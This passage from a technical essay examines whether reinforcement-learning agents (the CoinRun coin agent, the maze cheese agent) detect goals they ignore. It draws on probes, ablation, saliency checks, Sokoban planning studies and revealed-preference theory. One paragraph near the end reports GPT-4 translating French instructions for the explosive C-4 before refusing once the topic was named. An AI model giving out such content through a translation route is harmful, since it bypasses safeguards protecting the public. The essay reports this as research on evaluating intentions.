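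Suppose, with invented numbers, that the random policy survives as far as the coin in 70% of levels and the trained agent in 95%. Then the chance of touching a coin the agent has reached (h) is about 79% for the random policy and only 62% for the trained agent, perhaps because the trained agent jumps over more of the ground where coins lie. Without knowing how often each agent gets that far (q), the comparison is compatible with a slight attraction to the coin, with indifference, and even with a tendency to pass it by. The random policy is the wrong baseline for testing whether the agent detects the coin, although it was good enough to show that the standard agent doesn't chase coins.

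Capture rates are also an insensitive measure. The second agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained turns back for a coin it has passed, yet it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, only 16.20 points above the random baseline. Since such clear pursuit raises the rate so little, a weak influence of the coin on the standard agent would barely change it.

Individual scenes are more revealing. In one level, the coin lies near an edge with monsters behind it. The standard agent stays stuck on the left, apparently because of the monsters, while the second agent jumps straight to the coin and ends the level before they get near. Since the standard agent stays stuck even though going for the coin would get it out, this scene, like the one at the end wall, is strong evidence that the coin does not determine its route, at least in levels like this one. The coin could still slightly change the agent's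 action probabilities.

The second agent's training suggests that the network may have had information about coins all along. After its original training, the agent needed only 100,000 further steps on moved-coin levels, a two-thousandth of the 200 million steps in the standard recipe. That seems like little training for learning to detect coins from scratch. But this evidence is weak, because the reward function used in the further training had already learned to single out the coin from pairs of successive images, and the algorithm that inferred this function is proprietary. The paper also doesn't report how much of the standard agent's network the second agent inherited.

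### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The maze provides better behavioural evidence because the agent has to choose between the cheese and the corner, and a single step at the decision square shows which it prefers.

Mini and colleagues tested the 5-by-5 network in 5,239 mazes, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They then asked whether features of a maze could predict whether the network would reach the cheese.

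They tried eleven features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks, measured either in a straight line or in steps along the maze's corridors, and the eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the grid. Each feature went into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Six features beat this on their own, the best reaching 77.5%, and all six were distances from the cheese to something else. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help, whichever way they measured it.

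If the agent weighed the two destinations by distance, a nearby corner should have drawn it more strongly than a distant one. Apparently, distance weakens the pull of the cheese but has little effect on the pull of the corner.

The six useful features overlap heavily, since a cheese that is far from the corner in a straight line also tends to be far from it along the corridors. Mini and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with all six features on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only those whose weights never changed sign. Three survived:

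- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, a;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, b;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, c.

Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, which cuts the share of wrong guesses from 28.6% to 17.6%. The fitted equation is

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c.

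All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances is larger. If the distances are measured in standard deviations from their averages, as the size of the constant suggests, the probability is about 79% when all three are average. It falls to about 49% when the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact weights and rely on their signs and stability instead.

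The cheese-vector experiment, in which the agent mostly stopped turning towards the cheese, shows that the agent's choice depends on the cheese, and the regression shows where that dependence is strong. The regression alone doesn't prove that the agent detects the cheese. A mouse that couldn't detect it but wandered a little on its way to the corner would also find nearby cheese more often than distant cheese, because short accidental detours are more likely than long ones. But such detours could hardly produce a success rate of 71.4%.

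### Straight-line nearness

One of the three features, the straight-line distance to the cheese, is especially relevant to perception. It should be irrelevant to an agent that was simply good at collecting reward, because the discount on future reward depends only on the number of steps and the mouse can't walk through walls. If it matters even when the number of steps is the same, then how close the cheese *looks* matters. Mini and colleagues think visual proximity activates the agent's pursuit of the cheese.

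This could mean that the network detects nearby cheese better than distant cheese, and that the agent sometimes fails to pursue the cheese because it hasn't perceived it. But the channels halfway through the network track the cheese wherever it is, which makes this less likely. The effect of distance more plausibly arises when later layers turn the cheese's position into a move.

The effect itself is uncertain, however. Leaving out one feature at a time gives these accuracies:

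| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |

Dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the team found that dropping it did not lower accuracy. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are also so closely related that either can largely replace the other.

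The evidence for the number of steps is stronger because the team could test it by editing mazes, although dropping it from the regression reduces accuracy even less. In one pair of mazes, the path to the cheese is short in one and long in the other, while the straight-line distances that matter stay fixed. The mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese when the path is long. Mini and colleagues are therefore confident about the number of steps and more cautious about straight-line nearness, though they suspect that both affect the agent's decisions. Of the three quantities, the regression most firmly establishes the influence of the distance between the cheese and the corner where it used to be.

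### The networks that never leave for the cheese

These results all come from one network. Langosco and colleagues had trained others, varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A member of Mini's team found a few videos in which even the network trained on a 15-by-15 region did not collect the cheese.

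Mini and colleagues fitted the three-feature regression to thirteen of these networks, from the 3-by-3 region to the 15-by-15, using about 550 mazes for each.

| Distance | Networks with a negative weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 13 of 13 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 13 of 13 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 9 of 13 | −0.745 to +0.150 |

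The first two influences appear in every network, so the 5-by-5 network is not unusual in showing them. Straight-line nearness to the cheese has a less consistent effect. Its weight is zero in three networks and slightly positive in one, which is another reason to doubt that it has much effect beyond that of path length.

The table omits the networks trained on the 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 regions. These networks never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 squares, and a regression can't predict a choice that never varies. Mini and colleagues had a good technical reason to leave them out, but they are the two networks that misgeneralize most completely.

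They are also the closest counterparts to the CoinRun agent. When the cheese is always in the corner, its location is as redundant as that of a coin beside the end wall. The 2-by-2 region changes this very little. The mazes consist of rooms joined by passages, and the square diagonally next to the corner is always a wall, so the region has at most three open squares, none more than one step from the corner. An agent could go to the corner, take a step or two and collect the cheese every time without ever seeing it. A 3-by-3 region can have seven open squares, some of them several steps from the corner, so finding the cheese by sight starts to save time.

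The networks with the least reason to detect the cheese are thus the ones that never go after it at a distance. They would behave this way if they could not detect the cheese, but also if they detected it and the corner always had a stronger effect on their actions. The comparison also omits their behaviour close to the corner, because the sample excluded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. A network trained on the corner square alone might turn aside for cheese three squares away, which would show that it responds to cheese. Neither team reports testing this or comparing these networks' action probabilities with and without the cheese.

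## What probes and attribution maps can establish

When an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it perceives the target, researchers have to look inside the network, mostly with probes and attribution maps. Trinh and colleagues based their conclusion on a trained helper, which works much like a probe, and Hilton and colleagues based theirs largely on attribution. Both kinds of measurement can suggest a coin detector that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

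### What a linear probe measures

Suppose that a frame produces the activations h at some layer, written as a list of numbers. A linear probe for the coin computes

P(coin | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. The researcher freezes the network and adjusts only w and b until the probe's answers match the labels on a set of frames. The probe succeeds if it is also right on new frames. With more than two possible answers, such as the squares of a grid where the coin might be, the formula becomes softmax(Ah + b). Here A has a row of weights for each answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

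A probe's success may depend little on what the network learned. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour from an untrained classifier, so a probe on an untrained CoinRun network might also detect the coin's yellow pixels.

On ordinary levels, the probe may be detecting the end wall rather than the coin. The two appear together there, so a probe that detected only the wall would get almost every label right.

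A linear probe can also fit its training frames simply because the layer has many activations. The layer that Mini and colleagues studied in the maze network has 32,768, and a probe with that many weights can almost always fit 2,000 frames perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new frames exposes this, but only if they come from new levels. Successive frames of one level are nearly identical, so a probe that memorized half of them would do well on the other half.

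A high probe score can be hard to interpret, as an invented example shows. A researcher trains a probe on a middle layer of the standard CoinRun agent to detect whether the coin is in view, using frames from ordinary levels. The probe is right on 96% of 1,000 new frames, half of which contain the coin. A probe trained the same way on a network with random weights is right on 93%. Guessing would get 50%, so 43 of the 46 points above chance don't depend on the network's training. The other 3 points are probably not luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. But training may have produced them by making the network respond more clearly to the wall beside the coin.

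Suppose the researcher tests both probes on frames with no wall in view, half of which show a coin on a ledge. If accuracy falls to around 55% for both, the probes were mostly detecting the wall. If the trained network's probe stays at 90% while the other falls to 60%, training has given the network a coin signal that is still present when the coin is away from the wall.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, a language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's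 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was hardly more accurate on the real labels but far better at memorizing the random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

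Hewitt and Liang also found a real case of the 96-and-93 problem. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with random weights above the word-level input, so by accuracy alone, training added almost nothing. But their figures imply control scores of 65.2% for the trained layer and 75.7% for the random version, where individual words were easier to identify. The probe on the trained layer apparently relied less on recognizing words and more on what ELMo had learned. A strong score from an untrained network therefore doesn't prove that the trained one learned nothing.

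*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the method's assumption that the probe alone is responsible for accuracy on random labels. In Hewitt and Liang's results, this accuracy also depends on which activations the probe receives, so selectivity reflects both the probe and the activations.

Random labels have a more serious weakness as a control for the coin, because they can't rule out a probe that detects only the wall. Such a probe would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, which are unrelated to both the wall and the coin, so it would look highly selective. High selectivity in CoinRun therefore doesn't show that the activations encode the coin, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that activations encode the probed property.

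A better control leaves the suspected confound available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn how position predicts success, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

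The equivalent control for CoinRun would shuffle the coin labels among frames with the same view of the end wall. On ordinary levels, such frames nearly all have the same label, so the shuffle would change almost nothing. The control probe would then match the real one, and the researcher would learn nothing about the coin unless the data included frames where the coin is separate from the wall.

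### How a probe can miss the coin

The signal may be in a layer that the researcher did not probe. Trinh and colleagues took this risk by probing only the penultimate layer.

The network may also encode the coin in a form that a linear probe can't read. As a toy case, take two activations u and v, each either 1 or −1, and suppose that a coin is present exactly when they differ. No weighted sum with a threshold gets more than three of the four combinations right. But the next layer could easily compute

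max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u),

which is 2 when there is a coin and 0 when there isn't. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, hold that a model can't be using information on which a probe does no better than chance. That is reasonable near the end of a network, where they worked and where little computation remains. In the middle of a CoinRun network, several non-linear layers are still to come.

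Training a small non-linear probe alongside the linear one helps show whether a low score is due to the linear probe's form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports one set of models in which a linear probe scored only 0.560 in one layer and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the linear form did not explain the low score. Non-linear probes also have a greater capacity to memorize, which Hewitt and Liang measured, so controls matter more when using them.

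### Removing what the probe found

Elazar and colleagues test whether a network uses the information a probe can read by removing that information. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it relied on from the activations, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer, then run the rest of the network on the edited activations.

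They applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words. The table gives some of their results for the setting where BERT sees the word it has to predict.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
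| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's predictions evidently depend on parts of speech. A probe could also identify where phrases start, with accuracy far above the 59.3% it would get by always giving the more common answer, but removing this information didn't harm BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The coin could likewise be easy to decode from one layer but unused by later layers.

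The result for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Deleting 738 random directions ruined the predictions almost as thoroughly as deleting the 738 that the procedure selected.

Removing even the phrase starts took 36 directions, so deleting one direction and finding no effect is poor evidence that a network doesn't use the information. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Hilton and colleagues deleted a single direction to blind their agent to buzzsaws, and it could still avoid many of them.

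*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares two newer removal methods with the repeated-probe procedure. When the researchers gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input, its performance recovered better after either newer method, which suggests that these methods had removed less unrelated information.

### Maps that look right

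Unlike probing, attribution starts from the network's own output and doesn't train a classifier that might do the recognizing itself. But plain gradients reflect only the effect of tiny changes, and integrated gradients, the method Hilton and colleagues used, measures from an artificial baseline that may not resemble any frame of the game.

The signs in attribution maps are hard to interpret, as the CoinRun maps showed, and judging the overall picture by eye can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Two widely used methods, Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM, produced the same maps regardless. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures.

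"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that the outline of a bird remained visible in integrated gradients maps after much of the network had been randomized, but the signed values lost almost all correlation with the original map as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies each input by an averaged gradient, so the input's own pattern shows through regardless of the gradients. The same applies to activations inside a network. If a channel is active only at the coin, its attribution can be non-zero only there, and how later layers use the channel affects only the attribution's sign and size.

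Langosco and colleagues' maps are more trustworthy because they use plain gradients, which passed the randomization test. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's outcome depends on the images. With pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, Guided BackProp also passed. Researchers still apply the test to new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

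The two-object design would suit CoinRun, where the objects are the coin and the wall. A researcher could make attribution maps of the same frames for the standard agent and for one trained to seek moved coins. If both maps highlighted the coin equally, that highlighting could not explain why only one agent goes to the coin.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps, the pixel-level form of attribution, to study game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims it found in 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence. The paper then tested three hypotheses of its own by editing the state of Atari games, so that the game itself rendered each altered image.

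In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against rows of bricks, the maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to support the popular hypothesis that agents aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel remained but the highlighting changed. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers falsified the score, the agent played worse, by an amount that depended on how they falsified it, but the maps stayed much the same. The maps also seemed to highlight nearby enemies more, but moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

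Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. By that standard, when a map highlights the coin, researchers have reason to move the coin and measure again.

Edits to a game can also trace misgeneralization to perception. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) used such edits to show that a Minecraft agent punches a villager to death if he wears brown clothes and stands still under green leaves. They conclude that the agent mistakes him for a tree trunk. Atrey and colleagues had argued that a similar claim, that an agent shot a diver because it mistook him for an enemy, was impossible to falsify. The villager claim is easier to test because researchers can change the clothes, movement or leaves separately.

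### Plans in Sokoban

Studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, provide stronger evidence than either a probe or a map alone. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) identifies a representation that predicts an agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar agent, in which each layer keeps a grid of activations matching the 8-by-8 board.

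Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each of the main probes received only the 32 activations at that square and had 160 weights, which left little room for memorizing. To test how much the probes themselves were computing, the team trained others on the raw board, and these did far worse.

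They then used the probes' weights to change the agent's plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the weight vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the desired direction to the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so about 30% of the time. The method worked less well for pushing boxes, with success rates from 56% to 81%, but still much better than random vectors.

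*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspected every channel of a network of the same type, without using probes, and identified 59 that hold planned moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this gap, because erasing a random 37 of the planning channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

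They also examined the network's weights to see how it builds a plan. Some filters start a path next to a box or target, others extend it one square at a time, and negative activations at obstacles cut it back. The main results held in four other networks they trained separately.

This is much closer to an explanation than a high probe score is, because it connects the objects on the board to a readable signal, and that signal to the agent's moves. But a signal for the coin may not affect the agent's moves, so a similar study would need other evidence that the agent detects the coin.

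No one seems to have used probes or sparse autoencoders for a comparable study of a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features. The closest probing work on Procgen is the Heist study, but its agent pursues the objects in question.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) trained five kinds of agent on CoinRun and compared their attribution maps largely by eye, without moving the coin. It also trained a separate image compressor on frames from each agent's play and took sharp reconstructions as a sign of good internal representations. But the compressor never received the agents' activations, so its output can't show what the agents detect.

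*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to another game-playing agent, with the training objective

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖².

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations h, the second keeps the features z sparse, and the third makes the features predict the agent's action scores ℓ. The third term would be poorly suited to finding an ignored coin, because it favours features that matter to the agent's actions. Like probes, sparse autoencoders also need an untrained baseline, an issue that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses.

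### A test for the coin

A convincing test would extend the paired-frame comparison suggested for Hilton's network to three kinds of network with the same architecture: the standard agent, an untrained network, and a coin-seeking agent trained with the coin in random places. It would include several training runs of each agent and proceed as follows.

1. *Make paired frames.* Have the game draw each scene with and without the coin, and change nothing else. Put the coin beside the end wall in some scenes, and on ledges ahead of and behind the character in others. Draw a further version with a decoy, such as a yellow square of the same size. Keep some levels aside for testing.
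2. *Compare the activations at every layer.* Record how much each channel changes at the coin's position, and how much it changes for the decoy.
3. *Train probes at every layer.* Give each probe only the activations at one position, as Bush and colleagues did, which for a layer with 128 channels means 129 adjustable numbers. Train some probes on coins beside the wall and test them on ledges, and train others on ledges directly. Repeat with small non-linear probes.
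4. *Remove the signal.* Delete the direction that separates the average activations with and without the coin, and train new probes to check that nothing remains. Measure the change in the value estimate and the action probabilities, and compare it with the effect of deleting random directions.
5. *Insert the signal.* Take the difference that a coin makes beside the wall and add it to the activations for an empty ledge in another frame. Measure the same two outputs.

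Both frames of a pair show the same wall, so the wall can't explain a difference in the network's activations between them. The decoy is included because even an untrained network's random filters can respond to yellow. If the standard agent has learned to detect the coin, its activations should distinguish the coin from the decoy better than the untrained network's do.

| Result | What it would mean |
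|---|---|
| The probes fail even on the coin-seeking agent | The test is too insensitive to support a conclusion |
| The probes find the coin in the coin-seeking agent, but do no better on the standard agent than on the untrained network | The coin may be decodable, but there is no sign that training produced a detector |
| The standard agent's network has a learned response to coins beside the wall, but not on ledges | It detects the coin only in its usual surroundings |
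| The response also occurs on ledges, and removing it changes neither output | The network detects the moved coin and doesn't use it |
| The response occurs on ledges, and removing it changes only the value estimate | The critic uses the moved coin and the actor doesn't |
| The response occurs on ledges, and removing it changes the action probabilities but not the route | The actor uses the moved coin, but too weakly to pursue it |

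It would be hard to prove with probes that an agent is completely blind to the coin, because a probe can fail even when the information is present. Paired activations could prove it for a particular frame, since nothing after a layer could respond to the coin if the two frames produced identical activations throughout that layer. In practice, the difference will probably shrink without vanishing, and the researcher will have to compare it with the results for the decoy and the untrained network.

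The coin-seeking agent also serves as a control for interpreting a null result in the standard agent. Removing the signal should make the coin-seeking agent run past coins, and inserting it should draw that agent to an empty ledge. If both edits have these effects but neither affects the standard agent, the method is sound and the standard agent's later layers don't use the signal. Insertion is most informative when the standard agent responds to coins only beside the wall, because it then tests the later layers separately from the detector.

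## Whether an agent that does not detect a target can prefer something else to it

If a test like this found no response to moved coins anywhere in the standard CoinRun agent, many people would still say that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin. There is a short argument that they would be wrong:

1. To prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A when one distinguishes both.
2. An agent that doesn't detect the coin can't distinguish a ledge with a coin on it from an empty ledge.
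3. So the agent has no preference between the end of the level and the coin, although it may still seek the end of the level.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a small maze, then let each agent choose between a white line and a yellow one. Two of the agents did not prefer the white line. In the images the network receives, pure white and pure yellow differ only in the amount of blue, and these two agents seemed to ignore blue. They could still seek lines, but if they couldn't tell the two colours apart, they had no basis for preferring either.

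The definition of preference is the most doubtful step. Someone who overlooks a dish on a menu may still prefer it to the one she orders, in the sense that she would have ordered it if a friend had pointed it out. Perhaps the agent, too, has a preference about coins that does not show in its behavior because it does not detect them.

But no one can point out a coin to an agent that has no coin detector. Someone would have to build a detector into the network and connect it to the actor, and how they connected it would decide whether the agent went for coins. The original network therefore doesn't determine what the agent would have chosen. An agent that detects coins beside the end wall but not on ledges is more like the diner. Copying the signal for a coin beside the wall onto an empty ledge would be equivalent to pointing the coin out, and the agent's response would show whether it prefers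 to keep running.

### Unnoticed or disliked

Economists face a similar problem when they infer shoppers' preferences from their choices. In the standard theory of revealed preference, a person who picks x when y is available prefers x to y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, object that this inference assumes she considered y. She may have passed over y because she dislikes it or because she didn't notice it, as when someone reads only the first page of search results.

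In one of their examples, a supermarket displays up to four products, x, y, z and t, in two aisles with room for two products each. It puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them. The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle, and t goes in the first aisle only if there is a place left over. A customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y, but she visits only the first aisle. When only x and y are on sale, she buys y, and she never buys x while y is available. Her purchases therefore seem to show that she prefers y to x, although she actually prefers x.

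Masatlioglu and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this mistake. Write c(T) for what a person chooses from a set of options T. She prefers x to y if

c(T) = x and c(T without y) ≠ x.

The rule assumes that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. Suppose she chooses x when y is available, but chooses something else when y is removed. If she hadn't noticed y, she would still be considering the same options and would choose x again. So she noticed y, and since she chose x anyway, she prefers x to y.

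With all four products on sale, the customer buys z. If y sells out, the shop moves x to the first aisle and she buys x, so she prefers z to y. If z then sells out too, the shop moves t up and she buys t, so she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y, although she never chose x over y directly. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the rule and this kind of chaining find every preference that choices alone can reveal.

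### The rule in the maze

The following application to the maze does not come from the rule's source. Suppose that the mouse can reach the corner and the cheese, and that it goes to the corner. If a researcher removes the cheese, only the corner is left, so the mouse chooses the corner again whether or not it had noticed the cheese. The rule requires the choice to change, so the test can't show that the mouse noticed the cheese unless the mouse has a third option to switch to.

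Suppose the third option is a gem. In this invented example, the mouse usually goes to the corner when it can reach the cheese, the corner and the gem, but usually goes to the gem once the cheese is removed. Removing the cheese changed the choice, so the mouse had noticed the cheese and prefers the corner to it. If the mouse went to the corner in both cases, the rule would not apply, and the mouse might or might not have noticed the cheese.

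A third option is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can be inferred from the rule about a person whose choices are perfectly consistent, because she may have considered every option or only the one she chose. The maze network trained with the cheese fixed in the corner may well be such a case.

The assumption about attention could also fail in a network. The cheese's pixels might interfere with the network's response to a gem on the next square, even if nothing in the network detects cheese. Removing the cheese would then change the mouse's choice even though the mouse never noticed the cheese. Placing the cheese and the gem far apart would make this interference less likely.

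In a weaker test, a researcher could wall off the corner and let the mouse choose between the cheese and the gem. If the mouse went to the cheese, and did so less often when the cheese's pixels were missing from the image, it would be responding to the cheese. It would probably also detect the cheese when the corner is open, because each activation in the network's middle layers depends only on the nearby part of the image. Going to the corner would then show a preference for it over the cheese. The economists' rule doesn't support this conclusion, because economists allow what a person notices to depend on the other options, but the network's structure gives some reason to accept it.

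When choices reveal too little, Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest using other data, such as eye-tracking. If an eye tracker shows that a shopper considered y before choosing x, she prefers x to y, even if her choice never changes. In the 5-by-5 maze network, the eleven channels that follow the cheese can provide similar evidence. Looking at a product isn't the same as considering it, but steering the mouse using these channels showed that their signal can affect its choices. So when this mouse leaves the cheese for the corner, it makes sense to say that it prefers the corner in that maze. There is no comparable evidence for moved coins in CoinRun.

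### Goals without detection

Goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, does not require the agent to detect the target. Their definition compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. One kind treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a *device*, a fixed policy d that nobody optimized for a goal:

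p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices,

where η is how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and p_agent(τ) is, on average, larger than p_device(τ) there.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on simulated paths through a small grid. For a path to the square where the goal used to be, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the goal-directed explanations and 30 under the devices. If the logarithms are natural, the path was about 8 million times as probable under the goal-directed explanations. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting square changed, the devices fit slightly better, at 69 compared with 72 for the goal-directed explanations.

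This calculation uses only the agent's path, so a policy that never received the goal's position would get the same result as one that received it and disregarded it, if both took the same path. An agent that is blind to the coin can therefore misgeneralize its goal in this sense. This is compatible with the argument from blindness, which allows that the agent seeks the end of the level.

The two conflict only if someone treats the inferred reward function as a list of preferences. A reward function assigns a number to every possible step, including a step onto a coin. If it gives 1 for reaching the end of the level and 0 for everything else, the coin ranks below the end of the level, and so does every cloud in the background. The ranking comes from the notation, which cannot express that the agent has no preference about coins. The paper also acknowledges that the definition is hard to apply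 in practice, because it requires a sensible prior over goals and the sums quickly become intractable.

Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model misgeneralizes its goal only if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if it can be tuned to do the task much faster than it could learn it from scratch. If a model doesn't meet this condition, they call its failure one of capability. An agent with no information about coins might belong in this category, even though it dodges monsters well. But an agent could meet the condition by quickly learning to detect coins during tuning, so meeting it doesn't show that the agent could detect them before.

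A test of intention comes closer to the question of preference. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, hold that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop. Leaving aside their conditions for excluding side effects, an agent with policy π intends an outcome if, for some alternative policy π′,

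E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, outcome guaranteed],

where U is the agent's utility. Suppose that an agent gets a utility of 1 for the coin and nothing for the wall. Running to a coin at the end of the level gives 1, and standing still with the coin guaranteed also gives 1, so the agent intends to get the coin. If the utility comes from the wall instead, standing still gives 0, and the agent does not.

Ward and colleagues apply the test without knowing an agent's utility by checking whether its behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed. They treat a coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent as a guarantee. The standard agent kept going to the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

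A guarantee can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent notices it. If a neighbour secretly watered Alice's plants at night, she would go on watering them, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she didn't care whether they grew. An agent that does not detect the coin might likewise run to the wall to get it, because the coin was always there in training. It would then fail because it had a false belief about where the coin is. The permeable-wall experiment counts against this explanation, since an agent looking for a coin beside the wall should not have run straight through the wall every time.

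Ward and colleagues are aware of the difficulty. Their proof that the behavioural test matches an agent's own intentions covers only agents that act optimally under every change to the environment. It doesn't cover a coin-blind agent that wanted coins, because that agent would not always act optimally. They also describe a man, Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

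The test may have failed in the opposite direction with GPT-4, a language model. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the statement that guaranteed the outcome also gave GPT-4 new information.

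### Colour, shape and an invisible line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied why the maze agent, after being trained to reach a yellow line, mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified 5-by-5 maze and ran more than 10 million test episodes. In the main experiments, they trained 100 agents at a time that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels.

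A problem with the original result is that the agent could not always see both objects. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the two vanish independently, an agent that goes to whichever it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would go to the gem in 65% of trials without preferring it. The original agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so vanishing lines probably explain only part of the effect.

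The new maze kept both objects visible and used pure colours. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either of those colour channels. Which one it relies on determines what it can see later on a black background:

| Colour channel the agent relies on | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
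|---|---|---|---|
| Red | visible | invisible | visible |
| Green | invisible | visible | visible |

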